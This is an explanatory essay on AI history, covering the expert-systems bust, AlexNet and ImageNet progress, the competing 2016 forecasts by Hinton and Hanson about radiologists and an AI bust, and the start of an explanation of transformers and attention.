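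Ron Ohlander of DARPA was more optimistic. He expected a shakeout among the companies that sold machines and expert systems, but thought government funding would last and probably grow. John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would turn against AI, because he thought they would just become better informed. Someone in the audience asked him which expert systems had succeeded apart from his own. He named several but couldn't say how much they were used or what they saved.

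Ohlander was right about the companies but wrong about the funding. Schank's account is harder to judge. Many systems did disappoint, but the Lisp machine makers and the Fifth Generation project suffered at least as much from the rapid improvement of ordinary computers, which hardly came up in the discussion.

Mitchell Waldrop, the journalist on the panel, predicted that "various forms of expert advisors" would put people out of work, at least temporarily. He also worried about surveillance, imagining a program that could monitor telephone conversations. Both worries were premature, because the expert systems of the 1980s were too narrow to replace many people and speech recognition was still far too slow to follow a telephone call.

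### What survived under other names

Rules stayed in use after the boom. Oracle and other companies added rule processing to their database software. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that the industry sold the same basic idea in the 1990s under the name "business logic", and that rule-based automation became central to network security.

Configuration programs survived as well. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes one that AT&T used for telephone equipment and connected to its ordinary ordering and billing systems. Specifications prepared by hand had taken one to two weeks to reach the factory, but the program could send a valid order at the push of a button. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's, so people still had to update the program's knowledge. But the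 program stored that knowledge mainly as descriptions of each product, which software could check for contradictions.

People stopped calling such programs AI partly because the name had become a liability. A History of AI reports that Usama Fayyad, who finished a doctorate in AI in 1991, remembered that no company would hire anyone from the field. But the change began before the bust. At the 1984 panel, a man from one of America's 50 largest companies said his group was already trying to drop the term to keep expectations down. It also became harder to see what was special about the programs. On the same panel, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University suggested that a company might analyse its procedures for an expert system, find that eighteen rules covered everything, and write a simple program instead. He thought AI should get some of the credit for the resulting program.

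### Senator's comparison with large language models

Senator, an independent consultant, published his paper in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. He compares the expert systems boom with the current one in large language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. In both booms, one technique took over the field and needed special hardware. He counts one paper title that mentions large language models at the 2022 conference and 264 in 2025. He concludes from the 1980s that an AI technique is usually most useful as one component of a larger system, and he expects this to be true again.

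That lesson is probably the strongest part of the analogy, and it fits both XCON and AT&T's program. Senator also cites an MIT finding that 95% of companies' pilot projects with generative AI fail. But a pilot may fail because the technology can't do the work or because the company hasn't yet fitted it into its business. He accepts that some AI projects of the 1980s failed for the same non-technical reasons as other software. XCON would have looked like a failed pilot in late 1980. The analogy is weaker on how narrow the systems are, since a diagnostic program could help with only one small part of a doctor's job, while a language model can also draft letters and summarise records.

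The most striking difference he finds is the amount of money invested. Companies invested more than $252 billion in AI in 2024, compared with about $1 billion in 1985. The extra money doesn't make a bust less likely, and it would make one more expensive. The difference in hardware is more reassuring. Lisp machines sold in small numbers and lost to computers with a bigger market, but today's AI chips come from some of the richest companies in the world and already have a huge market.

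Expert systems and language models differ most in where their knowledge comes from. Somebody had to write each of XCON's 6,200 rules, whereas a language model learns from text, which largely removes the bottleneck that held back expert systems. However, a language model's mistakes are harder to fix. When the experts found 12 mistakes in XCON's test orders, John McDermott could correct the rules responsible. People can't correct a language model's weights so directly, and much of what it has learned comes from text that nobody has checked. If the current boom ends badly, unreliable answers are a more likely cause than a shortage of people to write rules.

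Senator thinks a boom can end in three ways: disillusionment, as happened with expert systems; a slow return to realistic expectations; or what he calls an explosion, where the technology does everything people hoped and transforms the world. He hopes for the slow return and thinks it is the most likely outcome, but he doesn't rule out an explosion. He lists superhuman intelligence, disasters caused by hasty deployment, malicious use and environmental damage from energy use as dangers, but he doesn't list job losses.

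## AlexNet and the return of neural networks, 2012

In autumn 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, built mostly from much older parts, won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin. Within two years nearly all the other contestants had switched to neural networks, and the third upswing in AI had begun.

Researchers in the first cycle had no way to train the units in the middle of a network, and backpropagation gave them one. Several people worked it out independently, including Paul Werbos in the 1970s and Yann LeCun and David Parker in the 1980s. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), published in Nature, made the method widely known and showed that the middle units could learn useful features on their own.

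In one experiment they gave a network facts about two families of 12 people, one English and one Italian, such as who Colin's aunts were. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input didn't indicate anyone's nationality or generation. After the network had trained on 100 of the 104 facts, one middle unit mainly distinguished the English from the Italians, another represented people's generation, and a third represented their branch of the family. The network got the remaining four facts right. Rosenblatt's perceptron could not learn features in this way because its wiring was fixed.

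### Convolution, and two decades out of fashion

In 1989, LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T's Bell Laboratories used backpropagation to train a network to read images of handwritten postcodes. It was a convolutional network, a design that the Japanese computer scientist Kunihiko Fukushima had introduced in 1980 with a different training method.

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in a picture. For example, a filter with weights −1 and 1 subtracts each pixel's brightness from that of the next. In a row of pixels with brightnesses 2, 2, 9 and 9, the results are 0, 7 and 0, and the 7 marks an edge. The same filter finds an edge anywhere in the row, so the network doesn't have to learn to detect edges separately for each part of the picture. Later layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones and so respond to larger patterns.

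This greatly reduces the number of weights. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which makes about 35,000 weights. If every unit in that layer had its own weight for every input, the layer would need about 44 billion.

Banks used LeCun's networks to read cheques, but most researchers remained unconvinced by neural networks. Networks with many layers were hard to train, and on most problems other learning methods did at least as well. Researchers joked that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title reduced its chances of acceptance at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference. Most computer vision specialists designed features by hand, writing formulas to describe each patch of a picture, for example by the direction of its edges. They then trained a fairly simple program to choose a category from these descriptions. As in the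 perceptron, most of the learning took place in the last step.

### More pictures and faster chips

Collections of labelled photographs were small in the 2000s. PASCAL, the leading image-recognition contest of that decade, still had only 19,737 images in 20 categories in 2010. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues presented a far larger collection, ImageNet, in 2009. They took nouns from an existing database of English words, searched the web for pictures of each, and paid online workers to check the pictures. By 2014 ImageNet had 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). From 2010 its creators ran an annual contest that used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training images.

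Graphics processors provided the speed. They were originally built to draw video games and do many simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks because most of their work consists of multiplications and additions that can be done at the same time. In 2006 researchers trained a convolutional network about four times as fast on a graphics processor as on an ordinary processor. By 2011 Dan Cireșan and his colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, had increased the speedup to 60 times, and their network won four image competitions between May 2011 and September 2012. AlexNet was therefore not the first neural network trained on graphics processors to win an image recognition contest.

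But vision researchers thought many of the data sets that neural networks did well on were toys. Jitendra Malik, one of the sceptics, told Geoffrey Hinton that only results on real-world pictures would convince them. Malik suggested PASCAL, but Hinton thought it was too small, so Malik suggested ImageNet.

### AlexNet's components

Two of Hinton's students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, took up the challenge. Krizhevsky trained the network in his bedroom at his parents' house on two graphics cards that had launched at about $500 each. A training run took five to six days. The team's paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes a network with 60 million parameters, made up of five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones.

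| Component | Earlier history | In AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 1980; combined with backpropagation in 1989 | Five layers |
| Backpropagation | 1970s; widely known from 1986 | About 90 passes through the training images |
| Rectified units | An old idea, revived in 2010 | Used throughout the network, except at the output |
| Dropout | 2012, by the same team and two colleagues | Used in two layers |
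| Graphics processors | Used for convolutional networks from 2006 | Two, with half of the network on each |
| Labelled images | ImageNet, 2009 | About 1.2 million |

A rectified unit turns negative totals into zero and passes positive ones on unchanged. Older networks used S-shaped functions, which flatten at both ends. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers together, and the slope of one common S-shaped function is never more than 0.25, so after five layers the signal has shrunk by a factor of at least 4^5, or 1,024, unless large weights make up for it. A rectified unit has a slope of 1 for any positive total. In a test on a smaller network, rectified units reached the same training error six times as fast as S-shaped ones. The team wrote that it could not have experimented with networks this large without them.

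Dropout reduces overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and then fails on new ones. AlexNet was at serious risk of this because it had 60 million parameters, while its 1.2 million labels provided only about 12 million bits of information, or about 10 bits for each choice among 1,000 categories. Dropout switches off each unit in a layer with a probability of one half every time the network is shown a picture. No unit can then rely on particular others, so each has to learn something useful alongside many different units. The team also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures, an older trick.

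Dropout was the main new idea, and it was only a few months old. The team's smaller refinements each made little difference. One, which scaled down a unit's output when its neighbours were very active, reduced the error by 1.2 percentage points, and another reduced it by 0.3. The change in size was much larger. AlexNet had about a thousand times as many parameters as LeCun's best-known network, from 1998, which had about 60,000. The team expected further gains "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics processors] and bigger datasets".

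### Why there are two winning scores

Contestants could give five guesses for each picture, and an answer counted as wrong only if none of them was the right category. A single AlexNet got 18.2% of the pictures wrong. Averaging the predictions of five similar networks lowered the error to 16.4%. Adding two networks that had first trained on all of ImageNet, about 15 million images, lowered it to 15.3%.

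Both scores are correct. Sources that compare entries on equal terms use 16.4%, because the networks behind it trained only on the images the contest supplied. The team's own summary gives 15.3%. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo group that used hand-designed features, scored 26.2%, so even a single AlexNet would have won easily.

### How far ahead of the trend it was

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at 3, 4 or 6 years of earlier progress, below the group's ten-year threshold for a moderate jump. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012, so it fell by 2.4 percentage points in the first year and 9.4 in the second. At the earlier rate, a 9.4-point fall would have taken 9.4 ÷ 2.4 = 3.9 years. It took one year, so the jump was equal to 2.9 years of earlier progress.

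However, getting from 50% wrong to 49% is presumably much easier than getting from 2% to 1%, so AI Impacts repeats the calculation with two other measures. With the logarithm of the error, equal proportional cuts count as equal progress. The other measure is 1 divided by the error, which is the average number of pictures per mistake. It rose from 3.55 to 3.88 and then to 6.10.

| Measure | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Years at the old rate | Jump, after subtracting one year |
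|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (percentage points) | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of the error (base 2) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Pictures per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

All three estimates are weak because the "old rate" comes from a single year's change. AlexNet had only two earlier winners to compare with, the minimum that AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* accepts. If the 2010 winner had scored 26.8% instead of 28.2%, the three jumps would be about 8, 11 and 14 years, and two would pass the threshold. A difference of that size could easily be an accident, since the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories between 2010 and 2011. The runner-up of 2012 also did slightly worse than the winner of 2011, which suggests that hand-designed features had little room left to improve. If so, AlexNet was further ahead of them than the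 calculation implies. Even a 14-year jump would be modest compared with the ten events known to AI Impacts that put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend.

The pace of improvement after 2012 is more informative, and it is easier to measure because the contest kept the same images. The winning error had fallen by about 9% between 2010 and 2011. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), it fell by 36% in 2012 and then by about a third a year on average, reaching 2.25% in 2017, when the classification contest ended. 2012 therefore looks like the first year of a much faster trend.

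The faster trend soon passed human performance. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a test of five untrained people, who typically got 81% of the pictures right. AlexNet was the first program to beat that. In 2015 another neural network beat a person who had practised on hundreds of pictures and got 5.1% wrong, although one person's score is only a rough standard.

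### How fast the field switched

Vision researchers were impressed when the team presented its results, but they argued about how general the success was. AlexNet named the main object in a picture, and it was not yet clear whether it would help find every object in a crowded scene, or whether other groups could reproduce the result.

These doubts lasted a year or two. The 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. In 2014 all of the top contestants did. Researchers also adapted AlexNet to locate several objects in one picture. On that task the best score nearly doubled between 2013 and 2014, from 22.6 to 43.9 out of 100. The training data also grew, but Russakovsky and colleagues estimate that each addition raised the score by only about 1 to 4 points, and they credit most of the gain to better methods.

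Companies took up deep networks as quickly as researchers did. Google bought the small firm that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had set up, and within a few years Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were using deep networks widely. Unlike the builders of expert systems, engineers could adapt a network trained on ImageNet to related tasks by training it on more examples.

### The same accuracy for a forty-fourth of the computing

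Progress after 2012 came from more efficient algorithms as well as larger computers. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) at OpenAI trained a series of later networks and counted the arithmetic operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the best of them needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. It did half as many on each pass through the data and needed only 1/22 as many passes.

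This compute-equivalent gain amounts to halving the compute needed about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown estimate that hardware became about 11 times as efficient over the same seven years. The two gains multiply, so a given amount of hardware spending went roughly 480 times as far.

Several ideas were responsible. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, used sparser connections and accounted for a factor of 4.3. Other researchers then found ways to keep the numbers passing between layers in a steady range, and to let a layer's input skip past it, which made very deep networks easier to train. Each idea was a modest improvement to an existing design, and together they contributed more than better chips did.

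The figure of 44 is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. But the measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the ideas that made AlexNet possible. Hernandez and Brown think this omission is the larger error. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) later estimated, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, that better methods halved the compute needed every nine months, with a range of 4 to 25 months. They found that methods and additional compute were about equally important.

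### What researchers had discovered

Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at UCLA who began his career during the second AI winter, argues that deep learning's success taught researchers more about the problems than about neural networks. A neural network is a function with adjustable parameters, and textbooks had explained for decades that such functions can represent almost any relationship between inputs and outputs. Nobody knew that recognising objects in a photograph was simple enough for a function of practical size, or that researchers could find that function from examples. Most had assumed that a program would need to reason with explicit knowledge of what dogs and hats are.

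When colleagues objected that dropout and rectified units were real breakthroughs, Darwiche replied that they were better techniques for fitting functions to data, which deserved credit but were not a new theory of the mind. He also thinks the field has lowered its standards. Early machine translation served government intelligence, where a mistake could cause a political crisis, but people now use it to read foreign web pages and are happy with the gist.

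In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, AlexNet's creators call the episode an "overdue paradigm shift". They recall that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers, they say, assumed that a network could never learn to classify objects just from pictures and the names of the objects in them. In their view, the conceptual change was to let the network learn its own features, and "learning beats programming" when there is enough data and computation.

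Darwiche is right that AlexNet contained little new theory. Even the idea of learned features was in the 1986 paper. But his point about lower standards doesn't explain AlexNet's victory, because the contest judged hand-designed features by the same measure. The two views are also closer than they sound. Finding that a hard task needs no explicit knowledge or reasoning is a discovery about the task, but it also overturned what most of the field believed about how to build such programs. AlexNet supplied the evidence in 2012, and producing it took a thousandfold increase in size.

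Darwiche saw nothing in these advances to justify fears of a machine takeover. He preferred to talk about automation and its familiar worries, such as the loss of jobs to cash machines, but he accepted that even limited AI could produce autonomous systems with "all kinds of risks". His own argument also gives a reason not to treat any list of those risks as complete. If progress depends on which tasks turn out to be simple enough, nobody can rule out in advance that dangerous tasks will be among them.

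## Two forecasts from 2016: radiologists and the AI bust

Late in 2016, four years after AlexNet, two people who knew AI well made opposite forecasts about it. Geoffrey Hinton, who had built AlexNet with two of his students, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had spent nine years in AI research, wrote that the AI boom would end in a bust like earlier ones. Ten years later, the United States has a shortage of radiologists and the boom is still going. Both main forecasts failed, but some of the reasoning behind them has held up well.

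Hinton reasoned that deep networks had become very good at classifying pictures, and that a scan is a picture. He called it "completely obvious" that they would do better than radiologists within five years, though The New Republic quotes him as adding that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that two other leading researchers on the stage raised no objection and that the argument seemed compelling at the time.

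### Large pipes and small ones

In *This AI boom will also bust*, Hanson asks readers to imagine two inventions, one that makes every kind of pipe cheaper and another so expensive per metre that it is only worth using for the very largest pipes. Most of the value of pipes lies in the many small ones, so the second invention can't do much for the economy as a whole, even though huge pipes make for spectacular demonstrations.

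He thought deep learning was an invention for large pipes, for these reasons:

1. Firms get most of the value of prediction from simple methods and small sets of data.
2. Deep learning works best with a great deal of data and needs specialised staff, so it suits only the largest prediction problems.
3. Because it is fashionable, managers also push it onto small problems, where it costs more than the old methods and achieves less.
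4. A few big successes can't remake the world economy in two decades, so a boom that depends on such hopes "must soon bust".

Hanson's main evidence was a remark he heard from a computer scientist, that most firms that think they want advanced AI really need linear regression on cleaned-up data. Linear regression is a much older method that fits a straight-line formula, for example to predict a shop's sales from its prices. Hanson posted the remark on Twitter and reports that almost all the people who had seen such projects from the inside agreed. This evidence is weak, though it fits what many companies were doing in 2016.

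Hanson was arguing against a 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University that 47% of US employment was at risk from computers, perhaps within a decade or two. He replied that if machines were about to do that much work, the firms selling them would soon take in a large share of the world's income, and customers would be reporting success almost everywhere. Even if self-driving vehicles displaced most drivers within a few decades, he argued, that would still be within the historical range for automation. Ten more occupations of the same size would have to lose most of their workers in the same period to put it clearly outside that range.

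The weak point in Hanson's argument is the second step. He assumed each firm would train a network on its own data, which is how most firms used deep learning at the time. With a large language model, the developer pays for the training once, and millions of people can then use the same model to draft a letter or fix a spreadsheet without any data or specialists of their own. The technology is still extremely expensive, but people can now use it for small tasks too. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. It also puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, at $100 billion a year by July 2026.

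A bust may still come, but after ten years nobody could say that it came soon.

### Small steps and AlphaGo

In September 2019 Hanson explained his scepticism in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He believes innovation consists mostly of many small improvements, with a few larger ones. The best locomotives, for instance, have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. In every academic field, the most cited papers receive only a fairly small share of all citations. He sees no reason to expect AI to be different, since he thinks intelligence is a large collection of specialised tools.

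The size of the steps affects how soon human-level AI could arrive. Suppose it is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one great discovery that could come at any moment, the chance that it arrives next year is about 1 in 200, which Hanson considered high enough to justify acting now. If it depends on thousands of small improvements, the date can vary much less, and arrival next year is practically impossible.

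But small steps can add up quickly. In the seven years after AlexNet, a series of modest improvements cut the computing needed to match its accuracy by a factor of 44. Hanson's evidence on innovation suggests that a sudden leap is less likely, but it provides little evidence about how many small steps researchers can take in a year, or how many remain.

The obvious counterexample in 2016 was AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind. In March that year it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, four games to one. A Go player has about 250 possible moves at each turn, so the combinatorial explosion is far worse than in chess. AlphaGo reduced the number of moves it had to consider by using two kinds of neural network. One suggested a few promising moves, and the other estimated who was likely to win from a given position. A search program then looked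 ahead only along the promising lines.

Lighthill had complained that people had to supply the heuristics in such programs. AlphaGo learned its own, first by imitating expert players' moves and then by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi with the same method and without any human games. So the method carried over, but only to other board games with exact rules.

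Hanson admitted that AlphaGo was a lump. It stood out if one expected every research team to make equal progress at all times, but he thought computing had produced lumps of that size for 70 years. He also mentioned an analysis that found AlphaGo was ahead of the trend for its date, but on trend for the computing power its makers had used.

That analysis supports his argument less than he supposed. If playing strength follows computing power, developers who increase their computing power quickly will get better programs quickly. An advance can fit the past relationship between strength and computing power and still arrive much sooner than people would expect from the number of years earlier progress took.

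### Impressive demonstrations in every boom

Hanson also argues from the outside view. In 1983, as a graduate student in physics, he read about dramatic AI demonstrations, became convinced that machines would soon outdo people at most kinds of thinking, and left for Silicon Valley to work on AI. He later concluded that such demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950. In a review for Reason, he recalled that leading academics had warned in the 1960s that machines might soon make workers replaceable.

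Enthusiasts reply that cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data make this time different. Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All* quotes Hanson's answer that most earlier booms had all three as well. He is right, but he ignores how much of each was available, and AlexNet had already shown how much difference scale could make.

Hanson was right that an impressive demonstration is poor evidence that human-level AI is near. It isn't evidence that human-level AI is far away either, because the boom that eventually produces it will have impressive demonstrations too. Distinguishing that boom from the others requires different evidence, and Hanson preferred to look at jobs.

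### Slow and steady job losses

Machines have displaced workers at a fairly slow and steady rate, and Hanson expected this to continue even if computers kept improving exponentially. This could happen if jobs differ enormously in how capable a machine must be to take them over. Suppose the required ability ranges over 20 factors of ten, with jobs spread evenly across them. Machines that become ten times as capable every five years would then take over 5% of all jobs in that time, or 1% a year, for a century.

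The result depends on the even spread, which nobody has measured. If half of all jobs lay within a single factor of ten, machines would progress slowly and then, within five years, become able to do half of all jobs. Econlib (2011) raised a related objection to an earlier version of Hanson's argument. An S-shaped curve looks straight for a long time near the bottom, so a steady record can't rule out a steep rise later.

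Hanson and Keller Scholl, then at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, tested for signs of such a rise in US data. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) uses 1,505 expert reports from O*NET, a US database of occupations, that rate from one to five how automated 832 kinds of job were between 1999 and 2019. Scholl and Hanson asked which features of a job predict its rating, whether those features changed over the period, and whether jobs lost pay or workers as they became more automated.

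Twenty-five ordinary job features explained more than half of the differences in automation between jobs. The best predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of work, which has more to do with older machinery such as conveyor belts than with deep learning. *Automation*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, reports no significant change over the 20 years in either the average level of automation or the features that predicted it. Changes in a job's automation did not predict changes in its pay or employment. Only one of the six statistical terms that might have shown an effect was significant, and it suggested that more automation goes with more employment.

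The study has two limitations. First, experts' standards may have drifted. Someone who rated an office job 3 in 1999 and someone who rated it 3 in 2019 may each have compared it with other offices of the time, and Hanson concedes that automation could have increased greatly without showing up in the ratings. Such drift would also make any effect on jobs harder to find. Second, the ratings cover every kind of automation, most of which has nothing to do with AI, so an effect of deep learning on a few occupations would barely show up in them. A May 2025 update to Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution* says that five more years of data don't change the results much, but even those years end before AI could do long tasks without help.

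On jobs, Hanson has been more right than wrong so far. Thirteen years after Frey and Osborne's estimate, far fewer than 47% of American jobs have disappeared. Todd, who thinks most people have underestimated AI, agrees that it has not yet had large effects on employment or economic output. However, payroll records give some reason to worry about young workers in certain occupations.

Hanson also suggested tracking AI's share of world income. Todd's $100 billion is only about 0.1% of the world economy, which supports Hanson's view that AI still does a tiny part of the world's work. The figure also illustrates the objection about curves, because if that share doubled every year, which is far from certain, it would reach 10% in less than seven years.

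### The estimate of a century

Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several. He distrusted researchers who gave a general answer of 40 or 50 years. He preferred to ask people with long experience how far their own specialty had come in the past 20 years, and assume that progress would continue at that rate. For example, if 20 years had covered a tenth of the distance, the rest would take another 180. Later, when the text generator GPT-3 was in the news, Hanson gave a median date of about 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* and said he was "pretty sure" it would not happen within thirty years.

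On the evidence of December 2026, a century is far too long. Todd describes a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. The researchers had expected much faster progress than Hanson did, and even their date now looks about 28 years too late. The professional forecasters Todd examined also underestimated progress in both programming and mathematics.

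Hanson could reply that he meant a machine able to do practically every job, and that no such machine exists. He told AI Impacts that computers couldn't even match a cockroach at managing its own body in a complicated environment. Strictly speaking, he hasn't been proven wrong. But his estimate depended on a constant rate of progress, and the rate has varied. He himself said that past experience would stop being relevant if the methods and incentives changed.

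Another of his signs has changed. In 2019 he said he would be very surprised to find anyone with broad experience of AI who thought it was almost there. According to the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, many experts began to predict in early 2026 that AI would very soon set off a rapid cycle of improvement. Expert opinion has swung back and forth before, so this is weaker evidence than the results in mathematics.

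In a review on Overcoming Bias of a book by the writer Calum Chace, Hanson had offered to bet $5,000 against $100 that AI would not have full human-level common sense within a decade. Those odds make sense only to someone who puts the chance of AI reaching that level below about 2%. He didn't name a test, so the bet would be hard to settle now.

The long estimate also shaped his view of the dangers. In 2019 he thought a hundred researchers, or even ten, might be enough to think about AI risk in the abstract. He compared trying to solve the problems so early to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. He thought engineers make systems safe once they have concrete designs to examine, and he agreed that computer security and faked videos were already worth working on. Capable systems now exist, so by his reasoning there is much more to work on today. He also did not think that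 incremental progress made unemployment the main danger, because he expected job losses to be just as gradual.

### What happened to radiologists

Hinton's advice would have done harm if medical schools had followed it. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, says the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years and that there is still a huge shortage. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports 7,469 vacancies in May 2026, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* notes that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Specialist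 training often takes five or six years, so people who started just after Hinton spoke have been filling posts since about 2022.

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* adds that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects radiologists and AI to interpret most scans together.

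His narrower claim has held up better. Knowable Magazine concludes that radiologists now have an AI tool that "matches or exceeds their performance". Some of the best evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women tested an AI system that marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, so that most needed only one radiologist. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026.

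Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual two readers, without increasing false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial shows that AI can replace many of the second readings of mammograms and improve the result. It doesn't show that AI can replace radiologists, because a radiologist read every mammogram. Still, a good part of what Hinton predicted had come true for one kind of scan within ten years, the longest he had allowed.

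### Why better tools need not mean fewer jobs

An economist told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that reading scans takes up only about 30% of a radiologist's time. Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. The law also protects their jobs. The public insurance schemes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and nobody has settled who is responsible when a machine misses a tumour.

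Demand has grown too. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The increase came partly from an aging US population and more people having insurance, and partly from AI tools that made scans faster and cheaper to produce.

Economists describe the effect of a lower price with the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly people respond to it. If *e* is 0.5, a 1% fall in price raises the amount they buy by about 0.5%. Now suppose a new tool multiplies each worker's output by *g*:

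- Each unit takes 1/*g* as much labour, so its price falls to 1/*g* of the old price.
- At that price, customers buy *g*^*e* times as much as before.
- Each worker produces *g* times as much, so the number of workers needed is *g*^*e* ÷ *g*, or *g*^(*e* − 1), times the old number.

For example, suppose 100 radiologists read 100 batches of scans, and a tool makes each of them 1.5 times as productive. The price falls by a third in every case.

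| Elasticity *e* | Batches demanded | Radiologists needed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 122 | 82 | Down about 18% |
| 1 | 150 | 100 | None |
| 1.5 | 184 | 122 | Up about 22% |

The same tool can therefore destroy jobs in one trade and create them in another. Herpfer gives the example of accountants. In the 1990s, people expected spreadsheet programs to eliminate their jobs, but the programs took over routine calculations and accountants moved into advisory work.

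The calculation assumes that wages stay the same, that labour is the only cost and that competition passes all of the saving on to customers. It also assumes that *e* is the same at every price and that nothing else changes demand. American medicine fits these assumptions badly, because insurers pay most of the bill and patients often don't know the price. In breast screening, health services invite women by age, so cheaper reading hardly changes the number of mammograms and *e* is close to zero. If each mammogram takes 44% less reading work on average, the total work for the people who read them therefore also falls by about 44%.

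The effect on the whole profession is much smaller. If AI saved 44% of the time spent on every kind of scan, which is generous, and scans take up 30% of the working day, it would save about 13% of a radiologist's time and raise output per radiologist by about 15%. With an elasticity of 0.5, that would reduce the number of jobs by about 7%. But if ageing and wider insurance also raised demand by 25%, the number of jobs would still grow by about 16%. So AI could have replaced some of radiologists' work even though their numbers grew, since there might have been even more of them without it.

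The formula also assumes that every extra scan needs some of a radiologist's time. If AI could do the whole job and the law allowed it, extra demand would create no work for radiologists, however strongly patients responded to the lower price. Herpfer expects most jobs to be reasonably safe in the medium run, but only as long as AI can't do all of their tasks.

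## The transformer: how much came from ideas and how much from computing power

After AlexNet, deep networks soon became the standard tool for images. Text took longer, partly because word order matters. In the mid-2010s the usual network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published in 1997. The transformer replaced it after 2017, and nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. They also use vastly more training compute than any LSTM did, so it is hard to tell whether the new design or the extra compute made them better. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 2025) reports experiments meant to separate the two effects.

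### From running memory to attention

An LSTM is a recurrent network, which means that it reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. At each word it updates the memory roughly like this:

new memory = (keep) × (old memory) + (write) × (information from the current word)

"Keep" and "write" are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at every word. Simpler recurrent networks had no such control, and old information faded quickly. If a network preserves 90% of a signal at each word, half a percent is left after 50 words. An LSTM can learn to set "keep" close to 1 for information that will be useful later.

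Suppose a network has read "The keys to the cabinet" and has to predict the next word. "Are" is much more likely than "is" because "keys" is plural. An LSTM must store that information while it reads the next three words, in the same memory that holds everything else it may need.

At each position in the text, a transformer uses information directly from all the earlier positions, through a calculation called attention, instead of keeping a running memory. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current word's query with the key of each word so far, which gives a score for each. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values.

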